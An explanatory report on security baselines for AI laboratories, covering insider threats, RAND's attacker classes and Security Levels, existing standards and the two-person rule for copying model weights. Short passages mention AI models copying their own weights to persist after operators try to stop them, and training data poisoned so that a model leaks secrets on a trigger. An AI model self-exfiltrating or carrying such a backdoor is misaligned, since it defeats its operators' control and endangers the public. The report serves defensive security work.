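# Security baselines for AI laboratories: insider threat, management support and recruiting security staff

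## What does an AI laboratory have to protect, and from whom?

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A laboratory spends very large sums on things that exist mostly as computer files and its staff's knowledge, both of which a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. Criminals, commercial rivals and foreign states all have reasons to try. Information security, the work of stopping them, has three traditional aims: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or systems without permission) and availability (systems run when people need them). Most of the debate about laboratories concerns theft, which is a breach of confidentiality. These companies have no common minimum security standard that they must meet.

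### The assets

The most discussed asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, supplied the vocabulary for much of the later work on the subject. It concentrates on weights because producing them takes the computing power, data and research that make a model hard to build. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A competitor would need all of those resources to reproduce such a model, but someone who copied the weights would need only hardware to run them and the model's architecture, the layout of its network. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

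Copied weights are worth more than most stolen software because they are nearly ready to use. The source code of a bank's payment system, by contrast, is of limited use without the bank's data, servers and engineers. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training. The developer cannot monitor users of the stolen copy, because it runs on somebody else's computers, and nobody can recall it. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Frontier models fill terabytes, which helps the defender somewhat because a copy on its way out is comparatively easy to notice. It also helps that most people who use a model never need to read the whole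 file.

The methods behind a model are a separate asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the weights report, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. A better way to select training data would count, as would a trick for running a finished model at lower cost. The sequel cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year.

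A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it doesn't provide a model to run immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained the technique before its publication could have made each of its later models markedly more usable, but would still have needed its own chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang could do little with a training recipe except sell it. It is hard to measure how far good methods can make up for scarce hardware. The report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. However, DeepSeek's much-quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the research that led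 up to it.

Laboratories also hold models that the public never sees. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, lists several kinds: models built for internal work such as AI research, versions without safeguards that staff use for testing, versions tuned to be more capable or more permissive in fields such as hacking, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Some are also more advanced than anything on sale, like the pre-release OpenAI model discussed in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* in July 2026. Such models can be more valuable to a thief than the public product because they may have no safeguards to remove. Some can access the systems the laboratory uses to train and run its other models, and outsiders rarely get to examine these unreleased models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that laboratories should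 guard the riskier ones more closely than their public flagship. To do that, a laboratory needs a full list of the models it is running.

Much of a laboratory's training data comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so RAND considered it less exclusively the laboratory's to guard. For this data, tampering may be a greater worry than theft. An attacker who adds altered material to a training set can damage a model without stealing anything, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a variant in which the altered data train the model to leak secrets when it encounters a particular trigger.

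Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so they have no reason to guard those weights against theft. They may still keep their training methods, data and next model secret, and those need as much protection as any other developer's. Thiergart considered the objection that guarding closed weights makes little sense if China catches up and releases its own models openly. She answered that the motive would shift from theft to sabotage, because two closely matched competitors gain a great deal by setting each other back. She gave no example to support this forecast.

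### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), a rough measure of the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; wholly untargeted attacks |
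| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure without access; or, for the insider, access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
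| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale ranks operations, so the same group can appear in more than one row. When a capable gang attacks thousands of firms indiscriminately, that operation is OC1 or OC2. The leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, by RAND's estimate, and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND's Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defences on a matching scale.

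All this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry, the laboratories and related fields, and with their help estimated how feasible each of 38 attack vectors was for each class of attacker. An attack vector is a distinct way of reaching the weights, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance (RAND, 2024). The experts agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, which is unsurprising because successful state operations tend to stay secret. If the estimates for states are wrong, they are probably too low, because a state reuses tools it has already paid for, and one more operation costs it far less than the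 whole capability did.

The table may also understate what attackers can do on a given budget, because it dates from 2024 and measures an attack largely in human labour, which AI has since made cheaper. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026. If that is even roughly right, a lone attacker with $10,000 can now attempt attacks that once took a team, and a laboratory that bases its defences on the old budgets will choose ones that are too weak.

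### Insiders

The third class is an odd mixture of insiders, who may have little money or hacking skill, and criminal syndicates, which have plenty of both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse the scale, explain that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. But the measures overlap only in part, so a laboratory can be well defended against criminal hackers and still be exposed to its own staff. The classification also fits badly when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee, because the operation combines a state's resources with an insider's access.

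*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses "insider" to mean anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, suppliers and former staff. Security writers often use the word only for people who misuse their access, deliberately or through carelessness.

Careless insiders mean no harm. Some are negligent. They know the rule but ignore it, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door or by putting off a software update. Others make mistakes, such as mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. CISA says organisations can make accidents rarer and limit the damage, but cannot prevent them altogether.

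Malicious insiders act for gain or out of a grievance, often over a missed promotion or a dismissal. Some take files hoping to advance their careers.

Recruited or coerced insiders act for someone outside the laboratory. CISA treats collusion with outsiders as a subset of malicious behaviour and says the outsiders are typically criminals who need someone with access. RAND's attack vectors include bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which the outsider gets an agent hired. The word "malicious" fits a bribed engineer better than a blackmailed one, who might report the threat if the company made reporting safe. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that an insider may also help an attacker without knowing it.

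Perimeter defences such as firewalls, logins and door badges keep out unauthorised people, but they do not stop insiders, who are authorised. A researcher with permission to read the model weights can copy them using a valid password and badge, and the transfer may look like ordinary work. Preventing or detecting this requires limiting what authorised people can do alone and recording what they do. The perimeter has also become harder to define because research now takes place in homes, shared offices and conference venues. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA added advice on hybrid and remote work when it revised its insider threat guide in September 2026.

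AI models may also be insiders. Thiergart argued that laboratories should treat their own models as a novel kind of insider that might try to copy itself out of the data centre. A more mundane risk is that an internal coding assistant with wide access shows employees material they have no permission to see.

### Controls, standards, baselines and certificates

A single rule can illustrate four terms that people often confuse. Suppose a laboratory's computer system prevents anyone from copying the weights until a second authorised person approves. That rule is a control, which means one specific security measure.

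A standard is a published set of controls or other requirements for many organisations to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of controls, NIST SP 800-53, which lists the two-person rule as "dual authorization". A baseline is a minimum set of controls for organisations or systems of a given kind. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) selects three baselines from the catalogue, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. None of them includes dual authorization, so a US agency could meet even the high baseline without it, though any organisation may add it.

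The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which does not itself certify anyone, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. A certificate is therefore only as demanding as those requirements. If they omit the two-person rule, a laboratory can hold a valid certificate even though a single engineer can copy the weights.

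### Why a common minimum matters

Without a shared baseline, each laboratory decides for itself how much protection to adopt. Protection costs money, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that defences against sophisticated adversaries will often constrain collaboration and slow development. A laboratory that adopts such defences may fall behind competitors that do not, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of a race to the bottom on security standards. A minimum that applied to all laboratories would remove part of this disadvantage.

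A theft can also harm people outside the company. If three laboratories hold models of similar ability, a hostile state needs to steal from only one, and it will presumably pick the one with the weakest defences. The other two laboratories' precautions then do little to protect the public. This argument is weaker when one laboratory is far ahead, because its model is then worth a harder and more expensive operation. RAND also wanted a shared understanding of security because, when a breach could harm the public, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the danger has consequences well outside the firm, and policymakers need a way to tell which attackers a company's measures would stop.

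Thiergart noted that the laboratories' security levels are not public, so both of the figures below are outside estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some still much lower. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated that the frontier companies were at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not a capable state.

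## What do existing security standards require, and what do they leave out?

A laboratory can base its security rules on the standards that industry bodies and governments have published for decades. The table lists those a US laboratory is most likely to encounter. Any company can follow most of them, but approval under the last two requires a government sponsor.

| Standard | What it requires | Who checks | What passing proves |
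|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that satisfy criteria from the US accountants' institute | An independent accounting firm | The controls the company listed are well designed and, in the fuller version, worked for some months |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A system for managing security risks | A certification body | The system operates within the boundary stated on the certificate |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Broad outcomes, with the methods left open | Nobody, unless the organisation hires someone | Nothing formal, because there is no certificate |
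| NIST SP 800-53 | A low, moderate or high baseline of controls | For US agencies, assessors who report to a responsible official | The official has accepted the remaining risk |
| NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC | Protection of sensitive government information on contractors' systems | The contractor, an outside assessor or the Department of Defense, depending on the level | The contractor may handle that information |
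| FedRAMP | SP 800-53 controls for cloud services | An accredited outside assessor, then the government | Agencies may use the service for data up to a given sensitivity |
| NISP (National Industrial Security Program) | Clearances, secure premises and an insider threat programme | A Department of Defense agency, in most cases | The company may hold classified information |
| ICD 705 | Construction and alarm rules for secure rooms | A government accrediting official | The room may hold highly sensitive intelligence |

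### Standards for companies in general

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report before entrusting it with data. The supplier's managers describe the system, list the controls they rely on and hire an accounting firm to test them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months. Because the managers write the description, a laboratory could limit it to the service through which customers use its models. The auditor could then issue a clean report without looking at the computers on which researchers train the next model.

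ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages security. The organisation must identify its risks, decide how to treat each one, and record which of 93 reference controls it applies and why it omits the rest. Auditors visit every year and renew the certificate every three years. The organisation chooses which of its operations the certificate covers, so a careful customer reads the scope statement before relying on it. The standard requires senior managers to take part, which gives security staff a regular chance to raise concerns with them. However, those managers may accept a risk. A laboratory can still pass if they conclude that theft by a foreign state would cost too much to prevent and document the decision properly.

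The NIST Cybersecurity Framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation uses it to compare the security outcomes it achieves now with the ones it wants. This comparison helps a security chief explain priorities to a board but gives an engineer little to implement. NIST has also drafted an AI version, the Cyber AI Profile. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that NIST's separate control overlays for AI will provide more detailed instructions.

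### Standards for government information

SP 800-53 is much more specific. It has 1,000 controls in 20 families, such as access control and personnel security, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). US agencies must use the catalogue, and NIST invites private organisations to use it too (*Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5*, 2020).

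To choose a baseline, an agency rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The highest of the three ratings decides the baseline for the whole system. A server that stores model weights therefore needs the high baseline if theft could harm the nation, even if an outage would only inconvenience researchers. The high baseline has 370 controls, according to the list at myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. The agency then tailors the baseline to its circumstances by adding, dropping or replacing controls. It must record a reason for each control it drops and get the decision approved.

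The main difficulty for a laboratory is that the baselines rest on assumptions that exclude some of the threats it faces. NIST's *SP 800-53B* lists insider threats and "advanced persistent threats" among the conditions its baselines do not address. The latter are skilled attackers, often working for states, who stay inside a network for a long time. NIST says an organisation facing either threat will probably need more controls from the catalogue. Laboratories face both, so even the high baseline is only a starting point.

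The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2022) makes up part of the shortfall. Its rules for US military and intelligence systems add controls to NIST's baselines, often with "Insider Threat" as the stated reason. For example, NIST's moderate and high baselines require an organisation to disable the account of a person who poses a significant risk. CNSS extends the requirement to systems with low ratings and sets a 30-minute deadline.

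FedRAMP applies SP 800-53 to cloud services that US agencies buy. A laboratory that sells a model this way must secure the servers that run it, which also helps protect the copy of the weights stored there. But the FedRAMP assessment can exclude the research network where staff build the next model.

SP 800-171 covers "controlled unclassified information", government information that is sensitive but not classified. The Department of Defense checks its contractors' compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors assess themselves at the lowest of its three levels, and the department sends its own assessors at the highest. These rules apply to a laboratory's weights only if a government contract requires it.

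The rules for classified work cover people and buildings as well as computers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Security Level 5 Task Force, summarises what ICD 705 and related rules require of a secure room. Its walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles speech, and shielding must keep electronic signals from escaping. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff have locked the classified material in approved containers, and within five minutes if they have left it out.

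A laboratory could build to this specification, but it could not get a government official to accredit a room for information that the government has not classified. The task force's draft instead has the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the room. This makes the scheme workable for a private company but removes the outside check.

### Guidance written for AI

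The AI-specific documents focus more on weights and training data, but they are mostly voluntary advice. In April 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, whose recommendations include keeping stored weights in a tightly restricted zone. It is mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else.

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both versions address developers directly. But because they also have to suit every kind of AI system, they require developers to protect their assets without specifying how capable an attacker the protection must stop.

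The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Foundational Security Practices* addresses AI laboratories more directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as an industry body, and the brief draws on member firms' publications and reports from their security experts. It recommends encrypting weights, monitoring how staff use systems, and "quorum-based access", which requires at least two administrators for security-critical tasks. It also refers firms to SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the NIST framework. The Forum notes that its recommendations may not apply to every firm in every situation, and the brief sets up no procedure for checking whether members follow them.

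Other guidance helps an organisation choose among existing controls. DoD (2025), a guide from the US Department of Defense, matches attacks at each stage of an AI system's life to controls from the CNSS rules. It covers only systems operated by or for the department, and each user decides which of the suggested controls to apply. For developers in general, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, offer a RAND tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers about a system. They do not intend it to replace compliance frameworks.

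NIST's own answer is a series of overlays, each of which adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, making an overlay involves selecting controls from SP 800-53, modifying them where the risks are unusual, adding guidance for the people who will implement them, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. An organisation that already uses SP 800-53 can then concentrate on the differences.

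In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing five AI overlays: one for generative AI, one for predictive AI, one for single AI agents, one for multiple agents working together, and one for AI developers. The developer overlay is the most relevant to frontier laboratories, since the other four mainly concern organisations that use or adapt AI. It would link SP 800-53 controls to advice NIST has already issued or drafted on secure software development and the misuse of models.

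Progress has been slow. As of its 20 October 2026 update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no finished overlay. (The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The page offered only the concept paper and a January outline (NIST, 2026) for the overlay on predictive AI, which a bank might use to assess loan applications.

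US agencies have been quicker to issue advice on AI agents that misbehave during training or testing. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies identify copying model weights as one of two particularly worrying ways an agent could persist after its operators try to stop it.

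### Following one control from the catalogue to a working rule

The two-person rule for copying weights shows how much an organisation still has to decide after it adopts a standard. The catalogue lists the rule as AC-3(2), an enhancement of its third access control. The official text, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, begins "Enforce dual authorization for" and leaves a blank for the organisation to fill with the commands or other actions it chooses. In an accompanying note, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and asks organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval in an emergency that threatens public safety.

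CNSS adds controls against insiders but, like NIST, leaves AC-3(2) out of its baselines, listing it only as something to consider when tailoring. It does require dual authorisation to protect audit records on systems with a high integrity rating, and again gives insider threat as the reason. A national security system could therefore meet its baseline even if an administrator acting alone could commit a theft but not erase the record of it.

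The supplement to SP 800-171 contains a stricter rule for contractors. The requirement, reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, calls for dual authorisation of critical or sensitive operations that affect controlled government information. But the highest level of the CMMC rule that took effect in December 2024 includes only 24 of the supplement's requirements, and dual authorisation is not one of them.

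The task force's draft overlay fits the two-person control more closely to a laboratory's needs. It tells organisations to focus on operations involving their most capable models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the laboratory's highest internal clearance. Software must enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a secret between the two people. The draft still leaves each laboratory to list the actions that need two approvals.

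A hypothetical laboratory might require a second person's approval for three actions: reading a complete set of weights from storage, sending any part of the weights outside the computers that train or run the model, and changing the keys or permissions that protect the weights. If the third action didn't need approval, an administrator could give a second account the power to approve requests and then use both accounts.

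An engineer at this laboratory who needs to move a model to a new data centre submits a request that names the model, the destination, the reason and the time. A custodian from another team reviews the request and approves it with a physical security key. Each person's approval releases half of the secret that decrypts the weights, so neither can proceed alone. The permission expires after four hours, and the system sends its log to a server that neither of them administers. An auditor can test these controls by asking an engineer to try to copy the weights alone, and by comparing a month's transfers with that month's approvals.

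A less careful laboratory could write "deleting the customer database" in the same blank and truthfully report that it has implemented AC-3(2). An outsider needs to see the list of actions as well as the control's name to know whether the control protects the weights.

Even under the careful version, the laboratory has to exempt some automated processes from approval, because servers must load the weights before they can answer customers and nobody can approve every restart. An engineer who can change the code of an exempt process may be able to copy the weights through it. The laboratory therefore also needs to control which code can run near the weights and limit how much data can leave.

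### Gaps around model weights

Many of these standards were developed for stored information, such as customers' records and government files, which an organisation can keep encrypted until somebody needs it. A large model in use is harder to protect. Its weights are spread across the memory of many accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the chips need the weights unencrypted to do calculations. While a frontier model is being trained, thousands of accelerators may exchange data continuously.

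Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data even while a chip is processing them, is one possible remedy. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), found that the technique was already available in new chips but that nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training. They expected the largest data centres to hold millions of such chips within a few years. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still saw weaknesses in the hardware. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depended on the host computer's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips did not claim that their products could withstand physical attacks. It is hard to write a detailed standard for a measure that engineers have not yet made work at the necessary scale.

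Mitch and colleagues also looked for gaps systematically, by comparing the 126 measures that RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five documents: SP 800-53, the ISO standard that explains the controls in ISO/IEC 27001, CISA's cybersecurity performance goals, the NSA's AI guidance, and the payment card industry's standard. Their table lists the most critical measures for which they found no explicit standard.

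Some of the missing standards concern the models themselves, such as monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, detecting adversarial inputs and outputs, and regularly testing whether the weights can be stolen, using both automated tools and human testers. The report also lists limits on how fast data can leave, which would slow a thief enough for defenders to react.

No explicit standard covers continuously checking every device with access to the model weights for signs of compromise, or using high-quality "honeypots", decoy systems that lure intruders into revealing themselves. Nor does any explicit standard cover keeping details of the security system secret, vetting investors, maintaining four independent layers of defence, or putting leak prevention ahead of the laboratory's other goals.

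SP 800-53 partly covers some of the measures in the table. For example, it has controls on decoys and on penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, but it does not specify what would be good enough to protect model weights. Mitch and colleagues also give no total for the measures without a standard, so their table is evidence that important gaps exist but does not show whether they affect a tenth of the 126 measures or half.

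Laboratories have not agreed on common standards either. Mitch and colleagues reviewed the security frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found references to SP 800-53, SOC 2, RAND's weights report, the NSA's guidance, an ISO standard on managing AI (ISO/IEC 42001) and an initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. They do not say which company cited which. They describe the result as a patchwork of frameworks, many of them not technical, and warn that the inconsistency may weaken security.

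A company's reference to a security standard in a policy document is weak evidence of what it does. Two laboratories could cite different standards and run much the same controls, or cite the same standard and apply it to different parts of the business. An outsider therefore cannot compare the companies' defences by the standards they cite. At least one laboratory wanted more uniformity. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to develop technical standards for AI security, and for confidential computing in particular.

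Mitch and colleagues wanted NIST to lead that work with help from industry, but feared that its careful procedures would be too slow for AI. NIST had finished none of the overlays 14 months after proposing them, which supports their concern. Setting a standard too early is also risky, because it can commit everyone to one method before engineers know which works best.

### Would general standards be enough if laboratories applied them well?

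One can accept all these gaps and still think that laboratories mainly need to do ordinary security properly. The Frontier Model Forum considers many conventional practices just as foundational for frontier AI as for other software, although it also wants AI-specific measures. NIST likewise says that organisations can manage risks to AI systems with methods similar to those for any software. A criminal with a stolen password gets into a laboratory in much the same way as into a bank, and phishing-resistant logins, prompt software updates and narrow access rights help in both places. The general catalogue already included the two-person rule. A security team that spends a year mapping its work to a new standard also has less time to fix faults it already knows about.

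This is a strong argument about amateurs and most criminals, but a weaker one about insiders and capable states, which NIST's baselines leave to further tailoring. Neither the Forum nor NIST supplies figures on how many attacks ordinary measures would stop. Such figures would be of little use, because a laboratory could defeat thousands of routine attacks and still lose its weights permanently to one well-planned operation.

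It makes sense to use the general standards as a floor and specify what to add. Some additions need no new research. A laboratory, a customer or a government could already require dual authorization for copying weights, using control AC-3(2). But protecting weights in use across a whole training cluster requires engineering work before a standard can be written.

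## What would a shared baseline for AI laboratories contain?

Most proposals for a shared baseline build on RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The report ranks classes of attacker and sets out the defences a laboratory would need against each. RAND offered these defences as benchmarks and warned that the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. In 2026, a RAND proposal for Security Level 3 (SL3) and the Security Level 5 Task Force's draft for the highest level turned parts of this work into controls based on NIST SP 800-53.

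### From attack vectors to Security Levels

RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Fifteen of them, in four categories, will be familiar to any corporate security team. They involve running unauthorised code on the company's machines, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, or avoiding it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Another five are specific to AI. In distillation, for example, the attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train an imitation.

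The remaining 18 depend less on ordinary hacking. Three are ways to get data out of systems that seem isolated, such as picking up the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Seven involve physical access, from planting a small device to a military takeover, and three go through suppliers. The last five target people or the organisation through bribery, extortion or an investor's influence.

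Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that could give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others exploit equipment that few people think of as a computer. Thieves got into the network of Target, a US retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. Each category is a separate route to the weights, so a laboratory cannot make up for a gap in one by spending more on another.

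RAND's feasibility scores for each class of attacker run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, the most basic level. If the attack targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the estimate assumes the company has that defence. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. The score also accounts for willingness, so an attack scores lower if the group could carry it out but would consider it too risky.

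RAND estimates that an amateur has a less than 20 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and a leading state more than 80 per cent. These estimates cover one step in a theft and a single operation, but many amateurs may try. If 20 amateurs each had a 15 per cent chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96 per cent. The true figure would be lower because amateurs share tools and run into the same obstacles. Even so, a laboratory can't ignore an attack just because each attempt will probably fail.

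RAND used the scores to help decide which measures each level needs. A measure against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class of attacker up to criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a laboratory needs defences against these vectors only at SL4 or SL5. RAND and the experts adjusted the lists over several rounds, partly to add back-up defences.

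| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a second login factor, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests, a response team on call at all hours | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights, approval by several people for copies, an insider threat programme | 2 |
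| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence | 8 |

Each level includes everything below it. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold if all the others failed, and testers attack each layer separately to check.

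The scores describe attacks on a weakly defended company, so they cannot show how often a criminal gang would defeat a laboratory at SL3. RAND's statement that such a laboratory would probably stop the gang is based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested it.

### Seven measures to take first

In 2024 RAND recommended seven security measures for laboratories to adopt first. It said laboratories should keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the software through which staff and customers use a model. They should also hire outsiders to attack their defences ("red-teaming"), build several layers of defence, run an insider threat programme, and adopt confidential computing. RAND said that none of these measures was widely used and that laboratories could put all of them in place within a year.

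Reducing the number of copies of a model comes early because the other measures depend on it. Access rules and monitoring protect only the copies that the security team knows about, and a thief needs only one copy. A laboratory may hold copies for training, research, staff use and its public service, and a customer may also run the model on its own premises.

The experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. The SL3 benchmark sets a separate limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

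Six of the seven measures belong to SL3 or lower. The experts overwhelmingly supported the seventh, confidential computing, but RAND placed it at SL4 because it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024.

### The 2026 proposal for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to protect weights against organised crime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 scores put a similar number, at most 30, within reach of these attackers and weaker ones, so the two reports probably cover much the same threats.

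Adapting SP 800-53 makes the proposal easier to adopt and check. Auditors and government contractors already use the catalogue's numbered controls, and a contract or a law can cite them. An assessor can test a control and record whether the laboratory passed, which is harder with the general descriptions in the 2024 benchmark. The proposal has fewer controls than the 370 in NIST's high baseline, but it isn't necessarily easier to implement, because one control may take an afternoon and another may require engineers to rebuild the software that every researcher uses.

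RAND designed the controls so that laboratories could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months, but the work may take longer. Two and a half years after RAND said that laboratories could adopt its seven priority measures within a year, security assessments still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. The delay may reflect the companies' priorities more than the difficulty of the work.

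The 2024 benchmark for SL3, for example, requires laboratories to keep weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less sensitive work. At least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints must separate public areas from the servers. Guards sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour, and staff search for unauthorised devices about once a month.

Other requirements apply outside the data centre. Staff must install critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems. A supplier whose employees or software could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the laboratory. The benchmark also includes the measures in SP 800-171, the standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information, so a laboratory that meets that standard already meets part of the benchmark.

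SL3 needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At least one member must have hands-on experience of state-level hacking, as an attacker or a defender. The laboratory also pays an elite outside team to attack it, and gives them its source code and an employee's login so that they can test what an insider could do.

### How SL3 would deal with one theft

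Suppose an engineer who plans to join a competitor tries to copy a checkpoint, a saved snapshot of a model's weights, to a personal cloud account. At SL2 this could well work. The checkpoint is on a company server and the system logs every access, but an authorised researcher may still be able to read the file. The log would help investigators later, when someone else already had the copy. RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 covers, but calls them one of the biggest risks for a laboratory at that level.

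At SL3, nobody can read the file of model weights directly, including the people who work with the model every day. They use software that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, it accepts text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further get two more functions, which pass numbers into the model and corrections back through it without revealing the weights. Reviewers have to watch for functions that look harmless but could leak the weights. For instance, if a function returned a single weight on request, an engineer could get all of them by calling it repeatedly.

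The engineer might instead request an authorised copy, as staff do when they set up a new data centre. Several people must approve each request, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The engineer could also change the reviewed software so that it releases the weights. A second person must approve any such change and security staff must examine it, so the engineer needs either an accomplice or a change subtle enough to deceive the reviewers. RAND stresses that the approval system must have no override, since an engineer could use one to force a change through without a second person's approval.

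Some research requires more freedom. One arrangement lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data the server sends back, so an engineer could steal the weights only very slowly. Another lets researchers work freely on computers with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or remove electronic devices. The engineer's best chance may then be to smuggle a storage drive into the room. The laboratory depends on physical searches to prevent this, and RAND expects them to become harder as devices change.

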